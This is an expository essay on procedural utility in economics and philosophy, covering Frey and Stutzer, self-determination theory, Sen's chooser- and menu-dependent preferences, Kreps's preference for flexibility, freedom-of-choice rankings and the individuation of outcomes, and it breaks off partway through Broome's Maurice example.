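# Procedural utility: whether an outcome is worth the same when someone else chose it

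## What procedural utility is

Procedural utility is the value a person gets from the way a result comes about, apart from the result itself. For example, an office worker chooses the second week of July for her summer leave. The next year, her manager assigns her the same week without asking, and it is the week she would have picked anyway. Her leave and pay are the same in both years. Many people in her place would still prefer the first year, while some would prefer the second because it saved them the trouble of choosing. Both groups value how the week was chosen, so both preferences reflect procedural utility.

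The Zurich economists Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, set out to bring this idea into economics, and they began from a similar case: faculty members are often unhappy with a decision when nobody has properly consulted them, even if they agree with it completely. The term itself is a little older. Frey and Stutzer (2001), in *Beyond Bentham*, had already used it, and they pointed back to Pascal, who knew in the seventeenth century that people enjoy the mere act of gambling, and to the economists Herbert Simon and Amartya Sen, who argued that models of choice should take in preferences about processes as well as outcomes. (Sen's name for a result together with the process that produced it is a "comprehensive outcome".)

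### The usual practice: utility from results

Economists use "utility" to mean how good a situation is for a person, by that person's own standards. Since the 1930s, they have mostly inferred it from people's choices instead of trying to observe it directly. Frey and colleagues point out that this method doesn't limit what people may care about. But the models economists build with game theory and expected utility theory (the standard account of choice under risk, which weights the utility of each result by its probability) generally assign utility only to results, usually sums of money.

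A model of that kind gives the worker's two summers the same number, so it predicts that she won't care which one she gets. If she does care, one can adjust the model by counting the process as part of the outcome, though that raises the question of when two outcomes count as the same. Theorists have disagreed about whether expected utility theory can accommodate procedural utility. Frey and Stutzer report that John Harsanyi thought the two were incompatible, while Peter Hammond denied that there was any process utility beyond what the theory already covers.

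### Three building blocks

Frey and colleagues build their concept from three parts, and each departs from normal practice in economics.

They treat utility as well-being, in the broad sense of pleasure and pain, good and bad feeling, or satisfaction with life. They measure it by asking people how satisfied they are, whereas most economists look at what people choose. They also include non-instrumental sources of utility, which people value for their own sake and not for what they lead to. A fair hearing may lead to a better verdict, which gives it instrumental value. Any value the hearing has for the person beyond that is procedural utility. They attribute this to people's sense of self. People care how they see themselves and how others see them, and procedures give them information about both.

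Together, these ideas define procedural utility as "the well-being people gain from living and acting under institutionalized processes", insofar as those processes support a positive sense of self by meeting certain innate needs. This is narrower than the definition at the top of this section, because it covers only institutions and includes a psychological explanation. It would exclude someone who simply likes picking her own lottery numbers, if no institution is involved and she gets no particular boost to her self-image. The broader definition is safer to work with because it leaves open why people value a process, which experiments can investigate.

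A later paper, *Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2005), sorts the sources of procedural utility into institutions as such, activities that people like or dislike for their own sake, and how other people treat them. The leave example mixes all three. The worker may value the rule that staff pick their own weeks, enjoy the picking, or be annoyed that her manager didn't ask. Frey and Stutzer also suggest that people may value the right to take part in political decisions even if they rarely or never use it. The worker might likewise be glad that the choice of week was hers and then let a colleague pick.

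Benz (2005), in *The Relevance of Procedural Utility for Economics*, also distinguishes procedural utility from outcome fairness and from intentions, which are easy to confuse with it. An employee who objects that a colleague got more leave is objecting to a distribution, and one who objects that her manager meant to spite her is objecting to a motive. An employee with neither complaint could still wish she had made the choice herself.

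### Autonomy, relatedness and competence

The innate needs in the definition come from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. For Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, a need is something a person's mind requires in order to stay healthy, much as a plant requires water. So wanting a thing badly doesn't make it a need. The test is whether people do well when they have it and badly when they lack it, including people who say they don't value it. Deci and Ryan list three:

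- **Competence** is the need to have an effect on one's surroundings and to attain valued results in them.
- **Relatedness** is the need to feel connected to others, to care for them and to have them care in return.
- **Autonomy** is the need to act with volition, so that what one does fits with one's sense of who one is.

They give the example of a man who sits down at the piano in the evening and loses himself in the music. If someone had coerced him into playing, the pleasure would be gone, though the notes would be the same. They also cite experiments in which giving people a choice made them more interested in a task for its own sake, while threats, deadlines and surveillance made them less so. For rewards, they rely on a meta-analysis of 128 studies that Deci himself co-wrote. It found that tangible rewards for doing a task undermine people's interest in it, a result they admit remains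 controversial.

Deci and Ryan distinguish autonomy from choosing for oneself, so their theory does not directly explain why the worker preferred the first summer. They complain that other psychologists wrongly equate autonomy with independence, and more recently Ryan and Deci (2022), in *Self-Determination Theory*, say that people can be "autonomously dependent" on their partners. On this view, a worker who trusts her manager and gladly asks him to pick her week has lost no autonomy, because she endorses the arrangement. Frey and colleagues, by contrast, take autonomy and competence to be strongly related to independence, and so expect people to dislike hierarchy.

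This gap matters when a delegate, such as a colleague, a device or an AI system, chooses in a person's place. The need for autonomy, as the psychologists define it, gives people a reason to mind when others overrule or ignore them, but no obvious reason to mind a delegate they have willingly appointed. If people turn out to mind that too, something else must explain it, perhaps the need for competence.

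### The arbitration study

Frey and colleagues' leading example is about lawsuits. *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (Lind, Kulik and colleagues, 1993) reports two studies of companies and individuals fighting tort and contract cases in the US federal courts. The court first sent the parties to arbitration, and each party could accept the arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. According to Frey and colleagues, some disputes involved up to US$800,000.

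The size of the award affected that decision, but the litigants' judgement of how fair the procedure had been had a stronger effect, although an economist would expect the award to drive the decision. This was true whether Lind and colleagues measured the award objectively or asked the litigants what they thought of it. In the second study, the researchers analysed companies and individuals separately, and both groups relied heavily on fairness.

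Frey and colleagues take this as evidence of procedural utility. In their view, a fair procedure gives people a say, which supports their sense of autonomy and competence, and shows them that they are respected members of the group. That may well be right, but the study doesn't establish it, for two reasons.

The litigants' view of the award fed into their view of the procedure, and those who liked what they got were probably more inclined to call the hearing fair. Lind and colleagues found that much or all of the award's effect on acceptance came through judgements of fairness. So Frey and colleagues put it too strongly when they say that fairness mattered "irrespective of instrumental outcomes".

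Lind and colleagues were testing a different idea, the "fairness heuristic", in which people use the fairness of a procedure as a shortcut when deciding whether to go along with an authority. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) likewise cite the study as evidence about why people accept authority. A litigant who thinks "they heard me out, so the award is probably about right, and a trial would cost me more" accepts the award for instrumental reasons, whether or not she enjoyed the hearing. The same worry applies to voice, the chance to state one's case. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who did early work on procedural justice in the 1970s, argued that people want a say so that they can influence the result.

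The study is also limited in scope, since it covers fair treatment and voice in cases where an arbitrator always set the award. That fits the original concept. Frey and colleagues say that procedural utility always involves people subject to a procedure in which others make at least some of the decisions. They expect it to matter most where the procedure is hard to leave, as it is for a party to a lawsuit. In support, they cite a survey by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, in which 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels the morning after a storm. When asked about a similar price rise where the customer had more alternatives, 63% thought it unfair.

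From here on, the main subject is who chooses, which is a separate matter from how fairly the chooser behaves. If the manager had consulted the worker at length, weighed everything she said, and then assigned her the week, the worker would have had a voice and fair treatment without making the choice herself.

### What choosing brings, and what choosing is worth

People often want to choose because they expect to get something better that way. This is the instrumental value of choosing. The intrinsic value of choosing is whatever choosing is worth when the result would be just as good if someone else chose. This intrinsic value can be negative. Frey and Stutzer note that a procedure can lower utility by demanding a lot of mental effort or by forcing people to make a decision.

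A person's willingness to pay for a thing is the most money she would give up to have it. Suppose the worker would pay up to 300 francs for the week in July and 200 for a week in September, and these are the only free weeks she has noticed. If she chooses, she takes July, worth 300 francs to her. If her manager chooses by tossing a coin, she faces what economists call a lottery, which is a list of possible payoffs and their probabilities. The expected value of a lottery is the average payoff weighted by those probabilities, here 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 200 = 250 francs. If she goes by expected value alone, choosing has an instrumental value of 300 − 250 = 50 francs.

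Suppose she also likes choosing for its own sake, and would pay 20 francs to do it even if she were certain to get July either way. She would then pay 70 francs in total to choose. If she instead finds choosing a chore and would pay 10 francs to avoid it, the total is 40. The table also includes a manager who knows her tastes and always picks July, and one who spots a free week in June that she had overlooked, worth 330 francs to her.

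| If she doesn't choose, the manager... | Instrumental value of choosing | Total if she likes choosing (+20) | Total if she dislikes it (−10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| always picks July | 0 | 20 | −10 |
| finds the better week in June | −30 | −10 | −40 |

With the coin-tossing manager, the worker who dislikes choosing would still pay 40 francs to do it, so we can't infer intrinsic value just from someone's paying to keep a choice. Conversely, in the bottom row, the worker who likes choosing gives the choice up because the manager is so much better at it. We can infer the intrinsic value directly from the worker's behaviour only in the middle row.

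The same problem affects field evidence. Frey and colleagues say that workers who value a procedure should accept a lower wage to work under it. If a worker turns down 4,000 francs a month at a firm where staff can't set their own hours and takes 3,900 at one where they can, she gives up 100 francs a month for the arrangement. But she may be giving up part of that for more convenient hours rather than for the right to choose them.

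The table also makes a simplifying assumption that the two kinds of value can be added together. Frey and colleagues warn that utility from outcomes and utility from processes are not perfectly separable. For example, people generally mind an unfair procedure more when the result is bad. A fair procedure can also make a poor result harder to accept, because it leaves a person with nobody but herself to blame.

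### Allowing for risk

A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as the lottery. For someone who dislikes risk, it measures the lottery's worth better than expected value does. If the worker would be just as happy with a sure 240 francs as with the manager's coin toss, her certainty equivalent is 240 francs, 10 below the expected value of 250. Someone who enjoys risk would have a certainty equivalent above 250.

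The instrumental value of choosing is now 300 − 240 = 60 francs, so a worker who places an intrinsic value of 20 francs on choosing will pay 60 + 20 = 80. An observer who went by expected value would put the instrumental value at 50 francs and the intrinsic value at 80 − 50 = 30, mistakenly including 10 francs that come from her dislike of coin tosses.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, use certainty equivalents to avoid this mistake. A decision right is the authority to make a given choice, which its holder may keep or hand over. Keeping it leads to one lottery, which they call the control lottery, and handing it over leads to another, the delegation lottery. They look for the point at which a person doesn't mind which of the two happens. At that point:

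*certainty equivalent of the control lottery + intrinsic value of the decision right = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery*

Suppose a person is indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. Valued purely as a gamble, the lottery she faces if she keeps control has a certainty equivalent of 100 francs, and the one she faces if she delegates has a certainty equivalent of 115. Since she is indifferent, keeping control must be worth another 15 francs to her, which Bartling and colleagues identify as the intrinsic value of the decision right.

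A figure like this measures what people are prepared to give up, whereas Frey and colleagues define procedural utility as well-being. The two can differ. Deci and Ryan regard an unusually strong desire for control as a likely sign that something has thwarted a person's needs in the past, just as an unusually strong desire for food may follow from hunger. If they are right, some of the people who give up the most to choose may be no happier for having done so.

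## How preference can depend on who chooses and on what else is on offer

In both summers, the office worker gets the second week of July off at the same pay. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) uses "culmination outcome" for an end result alone, apart from how it came about. A "comprehensive outcome" also includes who chose. Her two summers therefore have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes.

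In most economic models, people rank culmination outcomes. Sen argues that a person can just as well rank comprehensive outcomes and choose the best available one. She would still be maximising, as the models assume, but her choices would no longer show the regularities economists expect from a maximiser. He makes the case with two small social situations.

### The garden chair and the last mango

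A guest at a garden party sees which chair is the most comfortable. If a bossy host orders her into it, she is delighted, but if the host lets her choose, she takes a plainer chair. She doesn't like the plainer chair better, though someone watching her choose it might think so.

In the other situation, a person prefers mangoes to apples but won't take the last mango from a fruit basket, though he would be very pleased if somebody insisted he have it.

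To write this down, Sen attaches two labels to a person's preference, one for the chooser and one for the menu, which is the set of options the chooser has to pick from. The expression *x Pᵢ^(j,S) y* means that person *i* would rather end up with *x* than with *y*, given that person *j* is choosing from menu *S*. Let *S* be a basket with one mango and two apples, *S = {m₁, a₁, a₂}*, and let *T* be the same basket with a second mango, *T = {m₁, m₂, a₁, a₂}*. The fruit lover has these three rankings:

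| Who chooses | What is in the basket | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else (*j*) | One mango, two apples | *m₁ Pᵢ^(j,S) a₁*: mango over apple |
| The person himself (*i*) | One mango, two apples | *a₁ Pᵢ^(i,S) m₁*: apple over mango |
| The person himself (*i*) | Two mangoes, two apples | *m₁ Pᵢ^(i,T) a₁*: mango over apple |

The ranking reverses between the first row and the second, where only the chooser changes, which shows chooser dependence. It reverses back between the second row and the third, where only the menu changes, which shows menu dependence.

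The number of apples matters too. If he takes one of two apples, the next person can still have either kind of fruit, but if he takes the only mango, the next person must have an apple. He cares about what he leaves behind, and he is responsible for that only when he chooses. If someone else were handing out the fruit, a second mango would presumably not change which fruit he hoped to get.

A preference can depend on what else is on offer without depending on who chooses. Sen describes a person who would happily accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but who would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice between tea and cocaine. She no longer wants to stay for tea because she learns something about the host from the offer, and she would want to leave no matter who was choosing the drinks.

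### Why these preferences break the usual tests

Economists check whether choices are consistent by comparing what a person takes from different menus. One test is Property α, also known as contraction consistency: if a person chooses an option from a menu, she should still choose it when other options are removed. The fruit lover fails this test. He takes a mango, *m₁*, from the basket with two mangoes, but without the other mango he switches to an apple, even though *m₁* is still available.

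He also violates the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). Under WARP, a person who takes *x* over an available *y* should never take *y* from another menu that includes *x*. He took *m₁* over *a₁* when there were two mangoes, but *a₁* over *m₁* when there was one.

WARP matters because it lets economists infer preferences from choices. If a person's choices satisfy it on every menu of two or three options, economists can construct a single ranking that explains all of them. Without it, the inference can go wrong. For example, a host who sees the fruit lover take an apple might buy him a bag of apples for the journey home, when he would have preferred a different fruit.

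Sen calls a person's preference menu-independent if one ranking of all possible options also gives her ranking on each menu, once the unavailable options are removed. Someone who always chooses the best available option by such a ranking must satisfy Property α, because an option that beats nine rivals also beats any four of them. She must also satisfy WARP if the ranking is complete, meaning that it compares any two options, and transitive, meaning that if it places A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it places A at least as high as C.

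A person who fails Property α therefore either isn't taking the best option or has a ranking that shifts with the menu. The fruit lover's ranking shifts, but he has a clear one for each chooser and basket, and he takes the fruit at the top of it.

A person can pass both tests and still have menu-dependent preferences. Suppose someone ranks mango over apple over pear when all three are in the bowl, but prefers pears to apples when there is no mango. She takes the mango whenever there is one, and the pear when only apples and pears are left. Her choices fit the single ranking mango, pear, apple. An observer can't see that the mango reverses her ranking of the other two fruits, because she never picks either of them when there is a mango.

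Chooser dependence is even harder to observe. Both tests compare choices made by the same person, and a guest whose host assigns her a chair hasn't made a choice. Even from a long record of the chairs she picks for herself, an observer can't tell whether she would have liked the host to pick. To find out, the observer has to see her choose who picks the chair. The decision rights studied by Bartling and colleagues give people this kind of choice.

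One could also try to defend the tests by treating "a mango" and "the last mango" as different options, so that the fruit lover never reverses his preference. Sen objects that conditions like WARP have no content if we can redescribe the options whenever someone violates a condition.

### Four reasons to leave the best chair alone

Sen gives four explanations for the guest's behaviour, and they are quite different from one another:

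- She may expect to gain later from a reputation for generosity.
- She may think it morally wrong to grab the best chair and leave others with worse ones.
- Choosing may affect her well-being directly. For example, she may not enjoy the looks she gets as she makes a dash for the chair.
- She may be following an established rule of polite behaviour, without thinking about her reputation, her feelings or ethics.

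Only the third is clearly a case of procedural utility in Frey and colleagues' sense, where the process itself makes a person feel better or worse. Reputation is instrumental, since the guest gives up comfort now in return for favours later. A guest who leaves the chair on principle may be no happier for it, or even a little worse off. She acts on a preference for somebody else to choose, but her well-being might not explain why.

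These explanations also lead to different predictions. If the guest arrived first and nobody could ever find out where she had sat, reputation and disapproving looks would no longer hold her back, but a moral scruple would, and a habit of politeness might for a while. We can't tell which explanation applies by watching her at a crowded party, because all four lead her to the plain chair.

The guest and the fruit lover both do better when someone else chooses, and would decline to choose if they could count on the host to be generous. Frey and colleagues, by contrast, write mostly about people who want a say and resent not having one.

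Suppose the guest values the best chair at 10 francs and the plain one at 7, but taking the best chair herself would cause her embarrassment equivalent to losing 6 francs. Taking it would be worth 10 − 6 = 4 francs to her, so she takes the plain chair, which is worth 7. If the host puts her in the best chair, she gets the full 10. She would therefore pay up to 3 francs to have the host choose. That is less than the 6 francs of embarrassment because, when choosing for herself, she can avoid the embarrassment by taking the plain chair. So the amount a person would pay to avoid choosing doesn't directly measure how much she dislikes choosing a particular thing.

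I would be wrong to conclude from this that people generally like others to choose for them.

Both examples take place in front of other people and involve something one person can have only if others go without. The office worker's week in July, by contrast, need not deprive anyone. The examples also depend on the host acting unprompted. If the guest had told him privately beforehand that she would like the good chair, that would have been almost the same as claiming it by sitting down, and most of her reasons for holding back would apply again.

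Sen also takes the act of choosing seriously because people often have to choose before they have finished making up their minds. The traditional illustration is Buridan's ass, which stood between two haystacks, couldn't decide which was better, and starved. If the ass can't compare the haystacks, neither is best, since the best option has to be at least as good as every other. But neither haystack is worse than any other option, while starving is worse than both. For Sen, maximising requires only picking an option that is no worse than any other, so the ass should eat from either haystack. This suggests that a person who can't rank two options may be glad if someone else picks one, because it spares her a decision that her own judgement can't settle.

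### When the choice was never really hers

Other examples point the opposite way. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) imagines a graduate, Jill, who has just become a teacher, and asks whether it matters how that happened. Her society may have considered most occupations unsuitable for women and removed them from her options, including civil engineering, which she would have preferred. A local chieftain may have pressed her until she adopted his preferences, or a government official may have made the choice for her.

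Each of these would usually land Jill in a different job from the one she would have chosen freely. But Foster argues that even if the job were the same, a flawed process could change how we judge the result, because Jill would have had little autonomy and getting the job would have depended on luck and other people's whims.

Like the garden party host, the functionary chooses for someone else, but few people would expect Jill to be delighted. A career matters more than a chair, and nobody would have thought her greedy for choosing her own career. Foster is also judging Jill's situation from outside, whereas Sen's notation records what the person herself prefers, so Foster's objection would stand even if Jill didn't mind.

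The missing occupations also raise the question of how much a person's menu offers her. Foster, following Sen, calls this the opportunity aspect of freedom and separates it from the process aspect, which covers interference of the kinds Jill met with. Suppose nobody interferes with Jill and she becomes a civil engineer. Is she better off if she picked engineering from a wide range of attractive careers than if it was the only job available? This question is about the value of whole menus, whereas menu dependence is about whether the menu changes how a person ranks two options on it. Someone could prefer long menus to short ones and still rank mangoes over apples on every menu that has both.

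### Flexibility

On the traditional view, a menu is worth as much as the best option on it. Economists call this value the menu's indirect utility. If Jill knows that she wants to be an engineer, adding law and medicine to her menu does not make it more valuable to her.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an option from it later, and who may not yet know what they will want. Suppose a diner has to book a restaurant on Monday for Friday evening. She thinks she is equally likely to be very hungry or only slightly hungry by then. If she is very hungry, steak is worth 10 to her and fish 4. If she is only slightly hungry, steak is worth 2 and fish 8. One restaurant serves only steak, another only fish, and a third serves both.

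| Restaurant | Very hungry | Slightly hungry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Fish only | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Steak and fish | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The longer menu is worth 3 more than either short one, although she will eat only one dish. By the traditional rule, combining two menus gives something exactly as good as the better of them, here 6. Kreps allows the combined menu to be strictly better than both. His general formula is

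*V(A) = Σₛ max u(x, s)*

where *A* is the menu, *s* is one of the tastes the person might turn out to have, and *u(x, s)* is what option *x* is worth to her if she has that taste. For each taste, we take the value of the best option on the menu, and then we add these values up. The formula has no separate probabilities because *u* already includes them. With the diner's numbers, *u* is 5 for steak if she is very hungry (half of 10) and 4 for fish if she isn't (half of 8), which gives 5 + 4 = 9 for the longer menu.

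Kreps derived this formula by showing that, with finitely many options, it follows from a complete and transitive ranking of menus that meets two further conditions. The first is preference for flexibility, meaning that a menu is at least as good as any part of it. The second is that options which add no value to a menu also add none to a longer menu that contains it. If the diner gains nothing when the steakhouse adds a pie she would never order in place of steak, she also gains nothing when the restaurant with steak and fish adds it.

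The theorem shows only that she ranks menus as if she had a list of possible tastes, and different lists can fit the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, used a richer set of menus, which made the set of possible tastes essentially unique. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer commitment. A diner on a diet may book the restaurant that has no desserts because she knows she would order one at the other restaurant. She prefers the shorter menu, so Kreps's first condition fails.

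Flexibility gives a menu instrumental value. Fish is worth having on the menu because the diner might order it. If she knew on Monday how hungry she would be on Friday, the longer menu would be worth no more to her than the right short one. The formula also doesn't depend on who orders, so Kreps's diner cares about her menu without any chooser dependence. A waiter who could tell how hungry she was and brought her the better dish would give her the same 9.

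### Counting the options

Many people feel that a wide choice of careers would be worth something to Jill even if she had never wanted to be anything but an engineer. On this view, the freedom that a menu of options offers has value beyond that of the option she takes. Making this precise requires a rule for deciding which of two menus offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions for such a rule:

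1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves anything to choose.
2. Adding a second option to a one-option menu increases freedom.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each of these assumptions looks reasonable on its own, but together they imply that one menu offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options, whatever the options are.

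Ways of getting to work can illustrate this. By the first condition, a menu with only walking offers as much freedom as a menu with only the bus. By the third condition, they still tie when cycling is added to both, so {walk, cycle} ties with {bus, cycle}. A menu with only cycling also ties with a menu with only the tram, and adding the bus to both makes {bus, cycle} tie with {bus, tram}. Therefore {walk, cycle} ties with {bus, tram}, though they share no options, and the same reasoning works for any two pairs.

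The next step is to compare three options with two. By the second condition, {walk, cycle} ranks above {walk}. Adding the bus to both menus keeps their order, so {walk, cycle, bus} ranks above {walk, bus}. Since all pairs tie, these three options rank above every pair. Repeating the two steps extends the result to menus of any finite size.

Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle", so they were not recommending it. Their theorem is useful because anyone who rejects its conclusion must also reject at least one of its three conditions, and critics have objected to each of them.

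Sen objected to the first condition, that all menus with only one option offer equal freedom. Suppose he wants to walk home from the office. In one situation he may walk normally but may not hop on one leg, and in the other he may hop but not walk. The condition implies that he is equally free in both, which he found absurd, since he wants to walk and has no wish to hop. The second condition, that adding an option always increases freedom, has a similar problem, because someone who can already walk home hardly becomes freer when he gets permission to hop. In Sen's view, we can't judge how much freedom a person has without asking what she prefers.

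The third condition gives implausible results when options are nearly the same. A menu with only walking ties with a menu with only a red bus. If a blue bus is added to both, the condition requires {walk, blue bus} to tie with {red bus, blue bus}, even though the first menu offers two ways of getting to work and the second offers only buses of different colours.

Counting options also ignores why an option is missing. Jill has the same number of options whether her society bars women from engineering or there are no engineering jobs, but many people think only the first restricts her freedom. The philosopher Martin van Hees has tried to fix this by separating what is technically possible for a person from what other people allow her to do. One of his rules measures freedom by the share of possible options that others permit. Under this rule, a person who is allowed to do five of the ten things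 possible for her has less freedom than someone who has only four possible options but is allowed all of them.

The counting rule is defensible up to a point, because it ranks menus by freedom and not by how good they are overall. Someone could accept that a choice between two dreadful jobs contains more freedom than one excellent job, and still take the excellent job. But this defence doesn't answer Sen's hopping example, because he objects that permission to hop adds nothing even to his freedom.

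### Letting preferences back in

Accounting for preferences in a measure of freedom is difficult. In 1982, before Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested using the preferences a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position. An option is significant if some reasonable person would consider it the best on the menu. Adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged.

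Sen's walk home shows the difficulty, if we assume that every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Walking is a significant addition to {hop}, so {hop, walk} offers more freedom than {hop}. Hopping is an insignificant addition to {walk}, so {hop, walk} offers the same freedom as {walk}. So {walk} offers more freedom than {hop}, which contradicts the idea that all one-option menus offer equal freedom, an idea Jones and Sugden had also wanted to keep.

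So one of the principles must be given up, and which one depends on why freedom is valuable. Anyone who values freedom because it lets people get what they want can give up the equality of one-option menus, as Sen does. Someone else may value it because the effort of choosing develops a person's judgement, an idea that goes back to John Stuart Mill. On that view, one-option menus are equal, because being made to walk exercises a person's judgement no more than being made to hop. Sugden later argued for giving up the principle about significant options. If a person is struggling to choose between three careers, adding a fourth that is obviously better makes the choice easy, so the larger menu demands less thought.

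Sen's own proposal accepts that some menus can't be compared. As Foster describes it, the rule ranks menus using only the comparisons between options on which all of a person's possible preferences agree. Suppose the diner ranks a stew between steak and fish in both moods. The menu {steak, fish} has something better than stew for each mood, so it seems to offer her more than {stew}. But Sen's rule leaves the two menus unranked, because neither dish beats the stew in both moods. That seems too cautious if she will know her mood when she orders, but about right if she has to order on Monday.

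Puppe (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to "preference for freedom of choice"*, requires that every menu have at least one option whose removal would reduce freedom. He calls such options essential. This condition is much weaker than measuring freedom by counting options, which implies that removing any option from any menu reduces freedom. On the menu {walk, hop}, walking can be essential while hopping isn't, and then {walk, hop} offers as much freedom as {walk}. The condition doesn't specify which options are essential, so that can depend on preferences.

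Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, turned this into a way of comparing any two menus. They combine the menus, identify which options are essential in the combined menu, and rank the original menus by how many of those options each contains. Suppose one person may walk or hop home and another may only cycle. In the combined menu, walking and cycling are essential and hopping isn't, so each person has one essential option and they tie. Counting all the options would instead rank the first person's menu higher.

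Both older rules are special cases of this one. If every option is always essential, the rule amounts to counting options. If each menu's only essential option is the person's favourite, the rule ranks menus by their best option, as the traditional view does. Most real menus presumably fall between the two.

Unfortunately, the rule can go round in circles, as Puppe and Xu show with an abstract example that fits a city's transport. Suppose three bus routes are all worth having until a metro line opens, which makes every one of them pointless. A bicycle and a ferry keep their own attractions with or without the metro. Then:

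- The three buses beat the bicycle and the ferry, by three essential options to two.
- The bicycle and the ferry beat the metro, by two to one.
- The metro beats the three buses, by one to none.

We cannot say which of these menus offers the most freedom. Puppe and Xu find that their rule avoids such circles only under very restrictive circumstances. The rule also ignores how similar two options are, so it doesn't solve the problem of the red and blue buses. They conclude that a satisfactory ranking needs more information than a list of essential options.

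### Telling freedom from flexibility

It remains unclear what makes an option essential. Puppe and Xu favour no single answer, but they give conditions under which the essential options are exactly those ranked best by at least one of a set of preference orderings. The set could contain the views of everyone in a society, those of any reasonable person, or the different tastes that one person, like Kreps's diner, might have on Friday evening. The diner wants to keep fish on the menu because she might want it. A lover of freedom can rank menus exactly as she does, but may want to keep fish because a reasonable person could want it.

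Even someone who values options only for their flexibility can end up ranking menus by the number of options. Foster notes that if a person considers every possible ordering of the options equally likely to be her own, the value of a menu can depend only on its length. Suppose a diner who cares only about getting a good dinner faces three unfamiliar dishes and has no idea which she will like. Her favourite will be worth 3 to her, the next 2 and the last 1. A menu with one of the dishes is worth 2 on average. A menu with two has a two-thirds chance of including her favourite, and otherwise she will get the second best, so it is worth 2⅔. A menu with all three is worth 3.

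A preference for longer menus is therefore poor evidence that someone values choice for its own sake. It would be better evidence if the diner learned on Monday exactly what she would want on Friday and still preferred the longer menu, because flexibility couldn't then be the reason.

Changing who chooses also separates the desire for flexibility from the desire for freedom to choose. Suppose the functionary in Jill's case can choose from every career, knows her tastes perfectly, and gives her the job she would have taken. She has lost nothing if she valued a long menu only for its flexibility. But if she valued it as freedom to choose, his long menu is no use to her, because she has no choice to make.

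## When a difference in process makes a different outcome

Sen's fruit lover no longer violates WARP if "a mango" and "the last mango" are different outcomes. We can also distinguish outcomes by who chose them. If "a mango I took" and "a mango my host gave me" are different outcomes, there is nothing odd about preferring one.

Whether the trick is legitimate depends on the individuation of outcomes, the rule for deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. Hardly anyone would call a mango on a blue plate a different outcome from the same mango on a white plate, and most people would agree that a stolen mango is a different outcome from a bought one. It is harder to decide whether a mango you chose is a different outcome from the same mango chosen for you by someone else.

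### The cost of splitting outcomes at will

Suppose we include the menu in every option's name. The fruit lover then takes "mango from the two-mango basket" on one occasion and turns down "mango from the one-mango basket" on the other. WARP and Property α both compare choices from menus that share options. With the new names, no option appears on more than one menu, so nobody can violate either condition, even someone who picks fruit by rolling a die.

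This is the vacuity argument, which Sen uses against people who rescue WARP by redescribing the options. It applies to transitivity too. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells another of Sen's examples, in which a guest picks one of two desserts and the host eats the other. The guest picks a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when offered a big apple and a small one, she politely takes the small one. Her preferences form a cycle unless we count "the big apple, leaving my host the small one" as a separate outcome.

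That seems fair to the polite guest, but someone else might have the same cyclical preferences without manners to explain them. She starts with a small apple and pays a franc to swap it for an orange, another to swap the orange for a big apple, and a third to swap the big apple for a small one. She ends up with the dessert she started with and three francs less, which is a traditional reason for calling cyclical preferences irrational. But if "a small apple I gave up a big one for" counts as a different outcome from the small apple she started with, she hasn't wasted her money.

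Sen's notation labels the preference instead of renaming the fruit. This is more transparent, but it rules out no more than renaming does, because a person can have a separate ranking for every chooser and every menu, and any pattern of choices fits some collection of such rankings. Sen accepted this, arguing in a 1993 paper on the internal consistency of choice that we can't call a set of choices inconsistent without looking beyond them to what the person is trying to do.

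### The comparison with transaction costs

Frey and colleagues answer a related objection, that procedural utility is only utility from another kind of outcome and so doesn't need its own name. They grant that one can take this view if "outcome" covers everything people value, which is broader than its usual meaning in economics. They compare procedural utility with transaction costs, the costs of making a deal, such as finding a seller or haggling. One could say that these are costs like any others and that economics already covered them before they had a name, but the name still proved useful for explaining things.

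This is a good reply to someone who thinks the category is pointless, but it doesn't fully answer the vacuity argument. Transaction costs are useful partly because we can often measure them separately from the choices they help explain. A broker's fee appears on the bill whether or not it explains why a sale fell through. The comparison would fail if the only evidence for procedural utility were the odd choice it was supposed to explain.

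Frey and colleagues have separate evidence, because they ask people how satisfied they are. If staff who gained the right to choose their own leave were no more satisfied than before, that would count against procedural utility in their case, however we described the outcomes.

A rule that counts outcomes as different only when satisfaction differs would work for a guest who hates the looks she gets when she takes the best chair, but not for one who leaves the chair on principle and is no happier for it. The rule would treat taking the chair and being given it as the same outcome for the second guest, which would make her sensible behaviour inconsistent.

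### Broome's rule

The philosopher John Broome proposed a different test in *Weighing Goods* (1991): two outcomes are distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The colour of the plate normally gives nobody a reason to prefer one mango to another, so changing the plate doesn't change the outcome. Theft does give people a reason, so getting a stolen mango is a different outcome from getting one that wasn't stolen.

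Broome's example, as Mamou tells it, is a man called Maurice. Offered a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home. He picks Rome over mountaineering. But he picks mountaineering over staying at home, because he doesn't want to look like a coward. Writing *H*, *R* and *M* for home, Rome and mountaineering, his preferences are cyclical:

*H > R > M > H*

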